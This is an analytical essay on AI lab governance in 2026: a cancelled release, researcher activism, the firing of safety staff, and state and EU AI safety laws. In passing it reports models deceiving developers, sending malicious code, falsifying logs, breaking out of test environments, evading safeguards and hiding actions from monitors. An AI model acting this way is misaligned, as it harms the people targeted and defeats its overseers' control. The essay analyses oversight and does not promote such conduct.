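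Cancelling the release was bad for OpenAI's business. The company announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. This makes it less likely that the cancellation was a publicity stunt, meant to impress people with a model too dangerous to sell.

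GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was not a very demanding standard. On the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. It invented identities to deceive software developers and sent them malicious code. It often seemed to recognise that it was in a simulation, so the results may not predict how it would act in real use. The institute was still concerned, partly because the model also attacked targets it had described as real. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for behaving worse than GPT-6 Astra, which it had released only weeks before and continued to sell. It also said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra while working on these faults.

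### Who cancelled it

Jain is the only person publicly known to have been involved in the cancellation, but Jain may have made the decision, recommended it, or only explained it afterwards. A head of safety would normally oversee the tests and advise on the result. Under the framework, the decision belonged to Altman or someone he had designated.

Outsiders also don't know whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended cancelling, whether anyone argued for a launch, or whether the Safety and Security Committee used its power to halt a release. Jackson describes the decision as "seemingly unilateral", meaning that OpenAI made it without the government. That is probably right, but three months earlier officials had privately asked for a limited release of GPT-5.6, and the public learned about it only because Altman mentioned it.

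It is also unclear which rule, if any, OpenAI's leaders applied. Two fit the case well: the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o affair to let deception block a launch, and the requirement for stronger safeguards on a model with Critical hacking ability. The leaders may have applied either one, or they may have looked at the results and not wanted to sell the model.

The different outcome from April 2025 may be due as much to the evidence as to the rules. GPT-4o's measurements favoured a launch, and the only objection was that a few experienced testers felt something was wrong. GPT-6.1 Astra measured badly, and another launch followed by a scandal would have been very hard to defend so soon after Hugging Face. The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI will stop a model that fails its tests, but it isn't evidence of what OpenAI would do if testers again had only a feeling that something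 was wrong with a model that scored well.

### Whether a company should decide alone

Jackson, writing in Transformer, gives OpenAI credit for the cancellation but thinks the company should not have been the one to decide, partly because of its record. OpenAI had repeatedly failed to contain its own agents, and when they got into Australian government medical data, it did not tell officials for weeks.

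Any AI developer earns more if it has the best model on the market, so it has a standing reason to take risks. If one company holds back a model, its competitors do not have to do the same, and they may even be tempted to press ahead. Anthropic could profit from a delay at OpenAI, and companies further behind have a strong incentive to catch up. Jackson wants a regulatory framework in which governments assess each model and decide whether it is safe enough to release.

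The obvious objection to outside review is that only the developer has the evidence in time. OpenAI's staff had watched GPT-6.1 Astra in training, could run any test they liked, and could act on the results the same day. An outside body would have to get access, repeat the work and reach a decision, perhaps while the company prepared the next version. The institute's report on GPT-6 Astra came out weeks after the model went on sale. The government's record is not reassuring either, if Anthropic is right that much weaker models could also exploit the flaw behind the June export controls.

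This reply describes the situation in September 2026 well but is weaker as a defence of it. Outsiders lack the evidence mainly because companies don't give it to them early enough, and that can change. On 16 November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it was bringing in assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce to examine its models and monitoring on site. The company has also called for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment. This goes some way towards Jackson's position, though evaluating a model does not in itself include the power to block its release.

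A developer can also have the evidence without understanding it. OpenAI had the testers' comments about GPT-4o and launched anyway, and a second opinion might have helped. The case for letting the developer act first is much stronger when the action is to stop. A developer doesn't need a regulator's permission to cancel a launch, and a sensible licensing scheme would keep that right and require the regulator's agreement only to go ahead.

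### The four-part test

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test for telling real control from a reassuring description of it. When a company is asked who can say no, its answer counts only if it gives four things: a named person who owns the decision, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that somebody else can check, and a power to stop that someone has used, or has tested in front of independent observers. If nobody has used or tested that power, the company should admit it.

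They designed the test for a company's standing arrangements, and their paper covers neither of these decisions in its discussion of it. Applied to them with a little adjustment, it gives these results:

| | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | None; OpenAI writes "we" | None; Jain explained the findings |
| Date | Launch and withdrawal dated to the day; no date for the new rules to take effect | Announcement dated; date of the decision unknown |
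| Checkable number | None on how many testers objected | Worse than its predecessor on two tests; no count of challenges or changed decisions |
| Power to stop | Used after release | Used before release |

Neither decision passes, and the most serious failure is the missing owner. The framework does not fix this, because "the CEO or a person designated by them" may be different people on different days. Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge an owner on whether they had disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings in writing, not simply on whether the decision turned out badly. By that standard, whoever launched the GPT-4o update might have had a respectable defence. But they would have had to write down why a favourable user trial outweighed the testers' unease, and might have noticed the problem with the trial while doing so.

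The easiest gap to fill is how often OpenAI's leadership followed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. The company could count this because it already has the recommendations and the reasons for them on file. In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish test findings for major deployments, but not for models it cancels. Outsiders therefore have the least information about the decisions that the safety process affected most.

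OpenAI does fairly well at stopping or reversing releases. It withdrew a GPT-4o update from hundreds of millions of users in about a day, and it cancelled a major launch before anyone outside the company could be harmed. However, no independent observer is known to have watched either decision, and cancelling a release does not by itself end a model's use inside the company.

OpenAI has since reported progress on stopping models during research as well. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Training now runs without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has got online. For research workloads, OpenAI can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

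The test requires this kind of figure, and an outsider could check it with a stopwatch. But Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, the ability to switch a system off, from institutional control, which requires someone with the information, authority, independence and time to decide to use that ability. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's engineers took about two months to understand the first signs of trouble, and a faster switch would have saved very little of that time.

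## Researchers' pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026

Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter by members of Congress, which relied on The New York Times. By September 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were warning publicly, and executives were finding the warnings harder to ignore.

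### Where the leverage came from

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an Axios article, describes a small group of elite researchers who challenge executives, influence policy and complicate their companies' negotiations with Washington. Companies need highly specialised people to keep improving their models, and the best are extremely scarce. In 2025 competing offers pushed pay packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that loses one of them may have to spend a similar sum on a replacement, if it can find one. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep their top researchers.

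Curi reports that top researchers had favourable vesting schedules, which set when employees come to own the shares they were promised. Employees can feel bound to stay if they would forfeit shares by leaving, but these researchers presumably had less to lose by resigning than most staff did, and some were already rich enough not to need another job.

Researchers could also speak publicly. OpenAI and Anthropic grew out of a research culture that prized openness, and they let staff criticise company strategy on X. On 11 September Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted "I'm quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and added that he was very happy to be allowed to say so. Google DeepMind's contracts barred researchers from ever disparaging the company. In Hirschman's terms, exit (leaving) and voice (speaking up) reinforced each other at OpenAI and Anthropic.

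Curi relies largely on unnamed sources, some of whom were describing their own influence. She writes that some researchers had become nearly as influential as Altman or Amodei in setting the terms of the public debate over safety and regulation. Her conclusion does not extend to decisions about what either company releases.

### The petition of July 2026

The researchers' largest joint action came before the autumn. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, employees of several AI companies published the petition "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171. About a third of the signatories, 394, worked at OpenAI.

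*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argued that AI companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems. It said that society might need more time, but that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. Its signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

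The signatories asked for a means of slowing AI development, but did not ask anyone to use it yet. ABC7 San Francisco's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) therefore goes further than the petition in saying that staff urged the government to slow AI development. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, draws a similar contrast between the petition and a 2023 open letter in which Musk and others outside the leading laboratories called for an outright pause.

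Senior managers at both companies signed the petition: Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan at Anthropic, and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki at OpenAI. Anthropic endorsed it from its official account within a day. OpenAI said on its account that the world might at some point have to control the pace of AI, and that it wanted to help develop the means in an effort led by the US government. Neither company gave anything up by agreeing, because the signatories had asked the government, not their employers, to act.

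Meta was the only company where the petition exposed an open disagreement at the top. Huxiu reports that Zuckerberg wrote the same day that preaching AI doom and centralising control were themselves more dangerous, although Meta's chief scientist had signed. Other critics suspected that leading companies that had lost ground were trying to rewrite the rules through regulation. This motive doesn't fully explain the petition, because many ordinary employees signed it, but it may explain why the companies' official accounts approved it so quickly.

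### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

On 6 September, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, as saying that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared a safety standard. The best-known protest of the autumn began at Anthropic two days later.

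Jacob Coxon, aged 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. On 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and was quitting AI work. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

According to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under. He did not accuse either company of faking it. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also argued that private companies should not decide on their own whether to develop these systems.

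The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Five days later, *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a personal blog post, reported 169 million views. That was 28 times the audience for the 2024 resignation of Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's alignment work.

Coxon's former colleagues agreed with him while keeping their jobs, which is more unusual than resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The percentage is one person's estimate, which nobody can check. His statement about the missing plan is better evidence, because he is in charge of the work and the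 admission did not help Anthropic.

Amodei did not dispute the criticism either, saying "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and he published an essay on slowing the pace of AI. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI boss and Elon Musk back calls to put brakes on ‘reckless’* (2026), Amodei called for a global slowdown, and both Altman and Musk had backed him by 13 September. It was a rare agreement between the two, as Musk had spent the spring suing Altman. On 12 September Altman also promised independent evaluators continuing access to OpenAI, much like an employee's.

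paddo's less flattering summary of Amodei's essay is that it was a plan to keep building. The two descriptions are compatible. A chief executive can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone, which is the reasoning that Coxon had found unacceptable. Nor did Coxon have to convert Amodei, who had signed the July petition. The resignation may have pushed him to set out his position sooner and more fully, but it didn't persuade him to stop.

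### What changed at OpenAI

The pressure reportedly had more concrete results at OpenAI. Greg Brockman, now its president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill in California on independent audits. Researchers and other employees told Curi they had helped move the company from resisting regulation and candidates who favoured it towards working with state legislators.

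OpenAI gave a different explanation. A spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but told Curi that "what we're seeing in our own technology" ultimately drove the company's policy positions. Each side had a reason to prefer its own account. Researchers would like to think they had been effective, and a company about to negotiate with legislators would not want to seem as though its staff could overrule it.

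Over the summer, according to Fortune, Anthropic announced that its own models had also broken out of testing environments and into real computer systems. Further incidents involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google later came to light. In a letter to Altman dated 9 September, Senator Blumenthal said that OpenAI's agents had evaded its safeguards more extensively than the company had disclosed (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). He was also troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of these failures. At the end of the month, The Washington Post reported that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the safety practices of OpenAI and Anthropic.

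In the same week, executives from six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary safety pledge at the White House (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026). Sources close to the companies told Curi that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and were trying to make the rules as favourable as possible. A company with that aim might support a bill at the last moment whatever its researchers thought, especially if the bill was likely to pass anyway.

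The three reported changes are not equally good evidence of the researchers' influence. The cancelled donation is the best evidence, because researchers had attacked the group that Brockman was about to fund, though a large gift to a pro-AI campaign would have been politically awkward that autumn in any case. Political considerations explain the change on the California bill at least as well as the researchers' pressure does. The change on the Illinois bill may have come too early to be a result of that pressure. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported that Illinois enacted a law on frontier developers in July. If that is the bill Curi means, OpenAI must have supported it before Coxon resigned and probably before the petition.

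AI researchers were already scarce and well paid when the two OpenAI employees gave their warning about monitoring, and executives turned them down. By September, the break-in had proved the employees right, and legislators, journalists and regulators had started paying attention. Scarcity was probably enough to get researchers a hearing but not to win the argument, as at DeepMind.

### The dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

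On 1 October, the day after news of Brockman's cancelled donation, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had been posting about the dangers of AI. On 10 September Balesni had given the same estimate as Hubinger, a chance of more than 10% that AI would kill everyone.

OpenAI said that Korbak, Wang and Balesni had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A week later the three published a letter to the company's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny wrongdoing and give a separate explanation for each person.

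| | What they did | Their explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Dealt with METR as OpenAI's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation | Close contact was part of his job, and OpenAI was still writing its policies as the investigation went on |
| Balesni | Shared materials outside OpenAI while working on commitments between AI companies | He removed sensitive details first, kept his managers informed and believed that senior people supported the work |
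| Wang | Opened a sensitive email meant for an executive | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked for its removal; she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes |

Balesni worked on monitorability, which is how well people can follow what a model is doing. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or a program can check this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. Balesni was trying to get companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning nobody can read. On 1 September The Information had reported on a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that raised concerns about unreadable reasoning. The three say that they did not leak the information for the article and do not know who did, and that they had good reason not to leak it because the article undermined their efforts.

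It is harder to establish whether the dismissals were connected to METR, which OpenAI had brought in after the break-in. METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI's complaint included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. But *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct by the three without linking the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

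These statements are consistent if OpenAI did not object to METR's investigation but thought that Korbak had passed on something he should not have. The dispute would then be about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). The three write that policies for this unprecedented investigation were "being developed in real time". OpenAI could largely settle the point by publishing the policies and the dates they took effect.

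According to Constantin, later reports alleged that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) says that the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert, and that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. The alleged bugging might well have led OpenAI to treat private chats with outsiders more severely than it had a month earlier.

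Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, because people also use them for ordinary privacy or, as Sutskever did in 2023, to prevent leaks. But they also make it harder for the researchers to clear themselves, since chats that might have shown their innocence may no longer exist.

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. The researchers have not published their messages to METR or Greenblatt, or the materials Balesni shared. They may be unable to, because publishing internal material would expose them to the accusation they deny. They say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company, but Balesni's account does not make clear whether OpenAI agreed with him about which details were sensitive.

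### The claimed chilling effect

The three fired researchers say the way OpenAI dismissed them has left their former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang wrote that the message to staff was to expect the same treatment if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reports the claim that the company punished the three for being outspoken. OpenAI denies this, saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

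The evidence about OpenAI's motive is mixed. Nearly 400 of its employees had signed the July petition, and its chief scientist had publicly questioned the pace of development, so holding such views was not enough to get someone dismissed. But OpenAI dismissed three outspoken safety researchers at once over what appear to be three different matters. By the researchers' account, at least one of these was an accident that the employee had reported herself.

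Staff may become more cautious even if OpenAI's motive was proper. An employee who does not know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations with outsiders are safe, and the easiest precaution is to have fewer of them. Nobody has measured whether this is happening. The three have a personal stake in the matter. They had also already left when they described their colleagues' fears, though they presumably still had friends at the company.

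The dismissals also suggest that some employees have more leverage than others. Losing the people who make its models more capable would set OpenAI back. The three studied how to monitor and test those models, and Wang was a programme manager, so losing them was less likely to delay a product. The company may therefore find it easier to dismiss safety researchers, even when they have the most to warn about.

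### Congress and OpenAI's rules on outside contact

In a letter to Altman dated 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas described the three as "apparent whistleblowers" and asked the company 11 sets of questions. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal, and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place.

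The deadline was 13 November, and OpenAI is not known to have answered publicly. The signatories belonged to the minority party, so they could not compel an answer. In September, Casar had complained that OpenAI had not given members the information they requested about the break-in. According to the October letter, OpenAI's reply of 31 August did not mention the two employees' warnings about monitoring. The letter doesn't establish that the three were whistleblowers in the legal sense, which would depend on what they disclosed and to whom.

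In August, the Office of Representative Casar (2026) published a letter asking House Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies. A researcher seems to have testified since, because CBS News's report on the dismissals includes a video about an Anthropic whistleblower, presumably Coxon, repeating a warning in testimony. Even with a former employee's account of how a company worked, the House would need its current executives to answer for later decisions.

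The three had themselves asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to keep its models monitorable, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They were particularly worried that the company would use their dismissal as a pretext for ending its work with METR.

That did not happen. The embedded assessors OpenAI announced in mid-November included both METR and Apollo Research, which Balesni had helped to found. This largely meets the first request, though the letter probably contributed little, since OpenAI had promised such access before it dismissed anyone.

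No new rules on employees' own contacts with outsiders had become public by early December. These contacts matter because management agrees to the assessors' access and can define its scope, whereas a researcher who calls a trusted expert may raise a problem that management has not thought of or would prefer to keep quiet. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling such calls, since they could also reveal its secrets. But clear rules would protect both the company and the caller, and would place very little burden on the company.

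### An unelected group of researchers

Like an informal insider group, the researchers are unelected and have no membership list. The most prominent owe their influence to rare technical skills and a large audience on X, neither of which qualifies them to speak for the public. Curi writes that any deal the companies make with the government or one another will also have to "pass muster with their top scientists". She reports that researchers had complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach an agreement with the Pentagon, too.

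Sources told Curi that policymakers were frustrated with companies that changed their position on a proposal. One source close to the administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company no longer led on policy. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner.

The complaint has some merit. An official who negotiates with Altman needs to know that the company will honor what he agrees to. If a few employees can undo an agreement afterwards, the official has negotiated with the wrong people, and those employees never had to defend their position in the negotiations. But inconsistency can also be a sign that a company has learned something. A company that opposed outside audits but came to support them after its agents broke into another company's systems had a good reason to change its mind.

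The researchers' best defense is that they can warn and leave but cannot give orders. Coxon warned and left, and Anthropic kept building. Two people at OpenAI warned about monitoring, and executives overruled them. OpenAI was able to dismiss three of its critics immediately, and a security guard walked Korbak out. Executives can still order a training run or approve a release against the advice of every researcher who posts about it.

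This answer applies better to individuals than to groups. OpenAI's staff had no right to command anyone in November 2023 either, but they forced the board to take Altman back by threatening to leave together. A handful of people could have a similar effect if the company could not train its next model without them. They would not need a vote or a title, and executives might give way before anyone outside knew about the dispute.

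In 2026, however, most of the known pressure was public, so executives, officials and other researchers could answer it. The researchers also mostly asked for others to have more power. The petition's signatories wanted governments to develop a way to control the pace, and the three dismissed employees wanted outside auditors. Coxon thought private companies should not make such decisions alone, an argument that applies to a company's researchers as much as to its executives.

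Punishing public criticism would not necessarily reduce the influence of the few researchers a company cannot do without. They could still press executives in private, and outsiders would hear less about what the researchers asked for.

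## Laws on disclosure, audits and whistleblowers

In 2026 outsiders learned about safety problems at OpenAI and Anthropic mostly from the companies themselves or from staff who took a risk by talking. Three American states have passed laws that require some of this disclosure, and two of those laws protect some of the staff who report dangers. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

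These laws require a company to publish how it handles the gravest risks, follow what it published, and tell the state if something goes badly wrong. None of them requires a company to get permission before releasing a model. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains that the law lets companies design their own safeguards because they hold much of the expertise, and gives officials the means to check. Few people know this field. One of the report's writers has since moved to the state office that receives companies' reports, another has moved to Anthropic, and one of its advisers is now at OpenAI.

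### What companies must disclose

All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most duties fall on "large frontier developers", meaning those with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The revenue of parent companies and subsidiaries counts too, so xAI's total includes SpaceX's.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set danger thresholds, choose safeguards, use outside assessors and protect their model weights. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may black out trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information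 it removed and why.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat most of this wording. The main differences are these:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits a year later |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
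| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |

New York has also set up an office in its financial regulator to run the scheme. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the office can write its own rules, so it could require more information later without a new law.

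These laws address extreme harms. A "catastrophic risk" means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. Grok's sexualised images, Meta's romantic chatbots and GPT-4o's flattery fall outside this definition, however many people they affected.

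Companies have to report a "critical safety incident", which usually involves death, injury or an actual catastrophe. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring also counts, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test meant to provoke it. The Hugging Face break-in is a borderline case. OpenAI's agents falsified their logs, and the company was testing their hacking ability, not their honesty. But OpenAI's lawyers could dispute how much the episode raised the risk of a catastrophe.

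When the deadline starts may matter more than how long it is. California's 15 days run from the discovery of an incident. OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but grasped its significance only in July, so the company could say that it discovered the incident in July. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, and a regulator could argue that the traffic in May met that test.

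### Duties inside the company

The laws do little to identify who makes decisions within a company. California requires a company to describe the "internal governance practices" that put its framework into effect, but not to name anyone. New York and Illinois require a large developer to file a statement with three contact people, who may have no say over any model. A framework like OpenAI's, which leaves the decision to the chief executive or someone he designates, would apparently satisfy all three states' laws.

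Since 2026, California law has required large developers to follow their own frameworks. If OpenAI's framework promises a review by the Safety Advisory Group and executives skip it, the state can seek a penalty. However, developers have 30 days after changing a framework to publish the change, so executives could apparently relax a rule, release a model the next day and explain the change weeks later.

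The laws also cover internal deployment. The framework must say how the company reviews the evidence before it deploys a model "or use[s] it extensively internally", and how it deals with models that evade oversight. Every three months, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. In California the developer can choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York and Illinois officials must agree to the change. The summaries are exempt from public records laws, so a few state officials will see them, but journalists and most of the company's own staff will not.

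California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A company and a federal agency could therefore agree to secrecy terms that override some of the company's duties to the state.

### Audits in Illinois and California

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the state's rules on frameworks and transparency. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the documents to stay on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

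The Illinois General Assembly also told auditors to assess a company's internal controls in detail, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". This is the closest any of the three laws comes to addressing who actually makes decisions. An auditor who compared the framework with emails and meeting records might find that the official decision-maker had only signed off on what others had decided. But the audit would check compliance, not whether a release was wise, and a company with a vague framework could easily comply.

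The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the change as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. Few people can check this yet. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay until 2028 gives the field time to build expertise.

According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covered.

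In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a separate bill, SB 813, which sets up "independent verification organisations" to assess AI systems. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the scheme as voluntary and says it starts on 1 January. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Together the two laws should increase the supply of auditors, but developers in California can still choose not to use one. If SB 813 is the audit bill that OpenAI endorsed at the last moment that month, the endorsement committed the company to very little.

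### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for developers of the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show they meet binding duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The chapter is more specific about responsibility than the American laws. A signatory must assign oversight of severe risks to its board or an equivalent body, and ownership of them to particular managers. It must remind staff of its whistleblower policy every year and must not retaliate against those who take concerns to the authorities. Deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two to 15 days, with the shortest applying to major disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission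 can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, far more than California's $1 million.

Signatories should assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But they have to give the EU's AI Office a full report on a model only when they put it on the European market, so they might never have to file one for a model they keep inside the company.

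### Whom SB 53 protects

The whistleblower section of California's SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for a protected disclosure or make them sign a contract that forbids one. For a disclosure to be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk.

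Under SB 53, the disclosure must also go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem.

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco who assesses such risks discovers that a model in internal use has been hiding its actions from the company's monitors. The researcher has good reason to think this could lead to a catastrophe, and considers telling an outside evaluator, a manager and the attorney general.

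SB 53 would not protect the disclosure to the evaluator, who is not an official, a superior or a colleague. The company could dismiss the researcher for breaking a confidentiality agreement, even if the warning was correct and the evaluator kept it secret. If the researcher's job included working with that evaluator, the company would have permitted some contact, but the two sides could still disagree about how much, as OpenAI and one of the three researchers it dismissed in October have done. A federal testing agency would probably count as a federal authority, but the UK's AI Security Institute would not.

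The researcher is protected when telling the manager, even if the company has broken no law, but the manager doesn't have to act. The researcher might do better to use the anonymous channel that every large developer must provide. The company must then update the researcher monthly on its investigation. It must also share the disclosure and its response with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except anyone accused in the disclosure. Directors would then hear of a problem without relying on the chief executive to mention it or on a private memo like Sutskever's. But if only four or five people could have known about the model's behaviour, the company may be able to guess who reported it.

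SB 53 also protects reports to the attorney general. The report would be exempt from public records requests, and the attorney general could pass it to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. If the report revealed a violation of SB 53, the state could sue for a penalty, but the law doesn't give anyone the power to order the company to switch off the model.

If the researcher told the manager, the attorney general and the evaluator and was then dismissed, the researcher would first have to show that a protected disclosure probably contributed to the dismissal. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway, for legitimate reasons. This standard is hard for an employer to meet, but the unprotected conversation with the evaluator could count as a legitimate reason. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the researcher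 to tell the manager or the attorney general, but not the evaluator.

An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety incidents is not a covered employee under California's AI law. The state's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting illegal conduct, but probably not for reporting a danger that breaks no law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, says late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, also criticizes the AI law but calls it a step forward because it protects internal reporting and requires companies to tell staff their rights.

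It is reasonable to keep the list of recipients short, because officials and managers can keep secrets and a law that protected disclosures to any outside expert would also protect careless disclosures. But a manager may not be independent enough to judge a warning, and an attorney general's office may not have the expertise. California could add the auditors on its new register to the list, since they would have to meet standards of independence.

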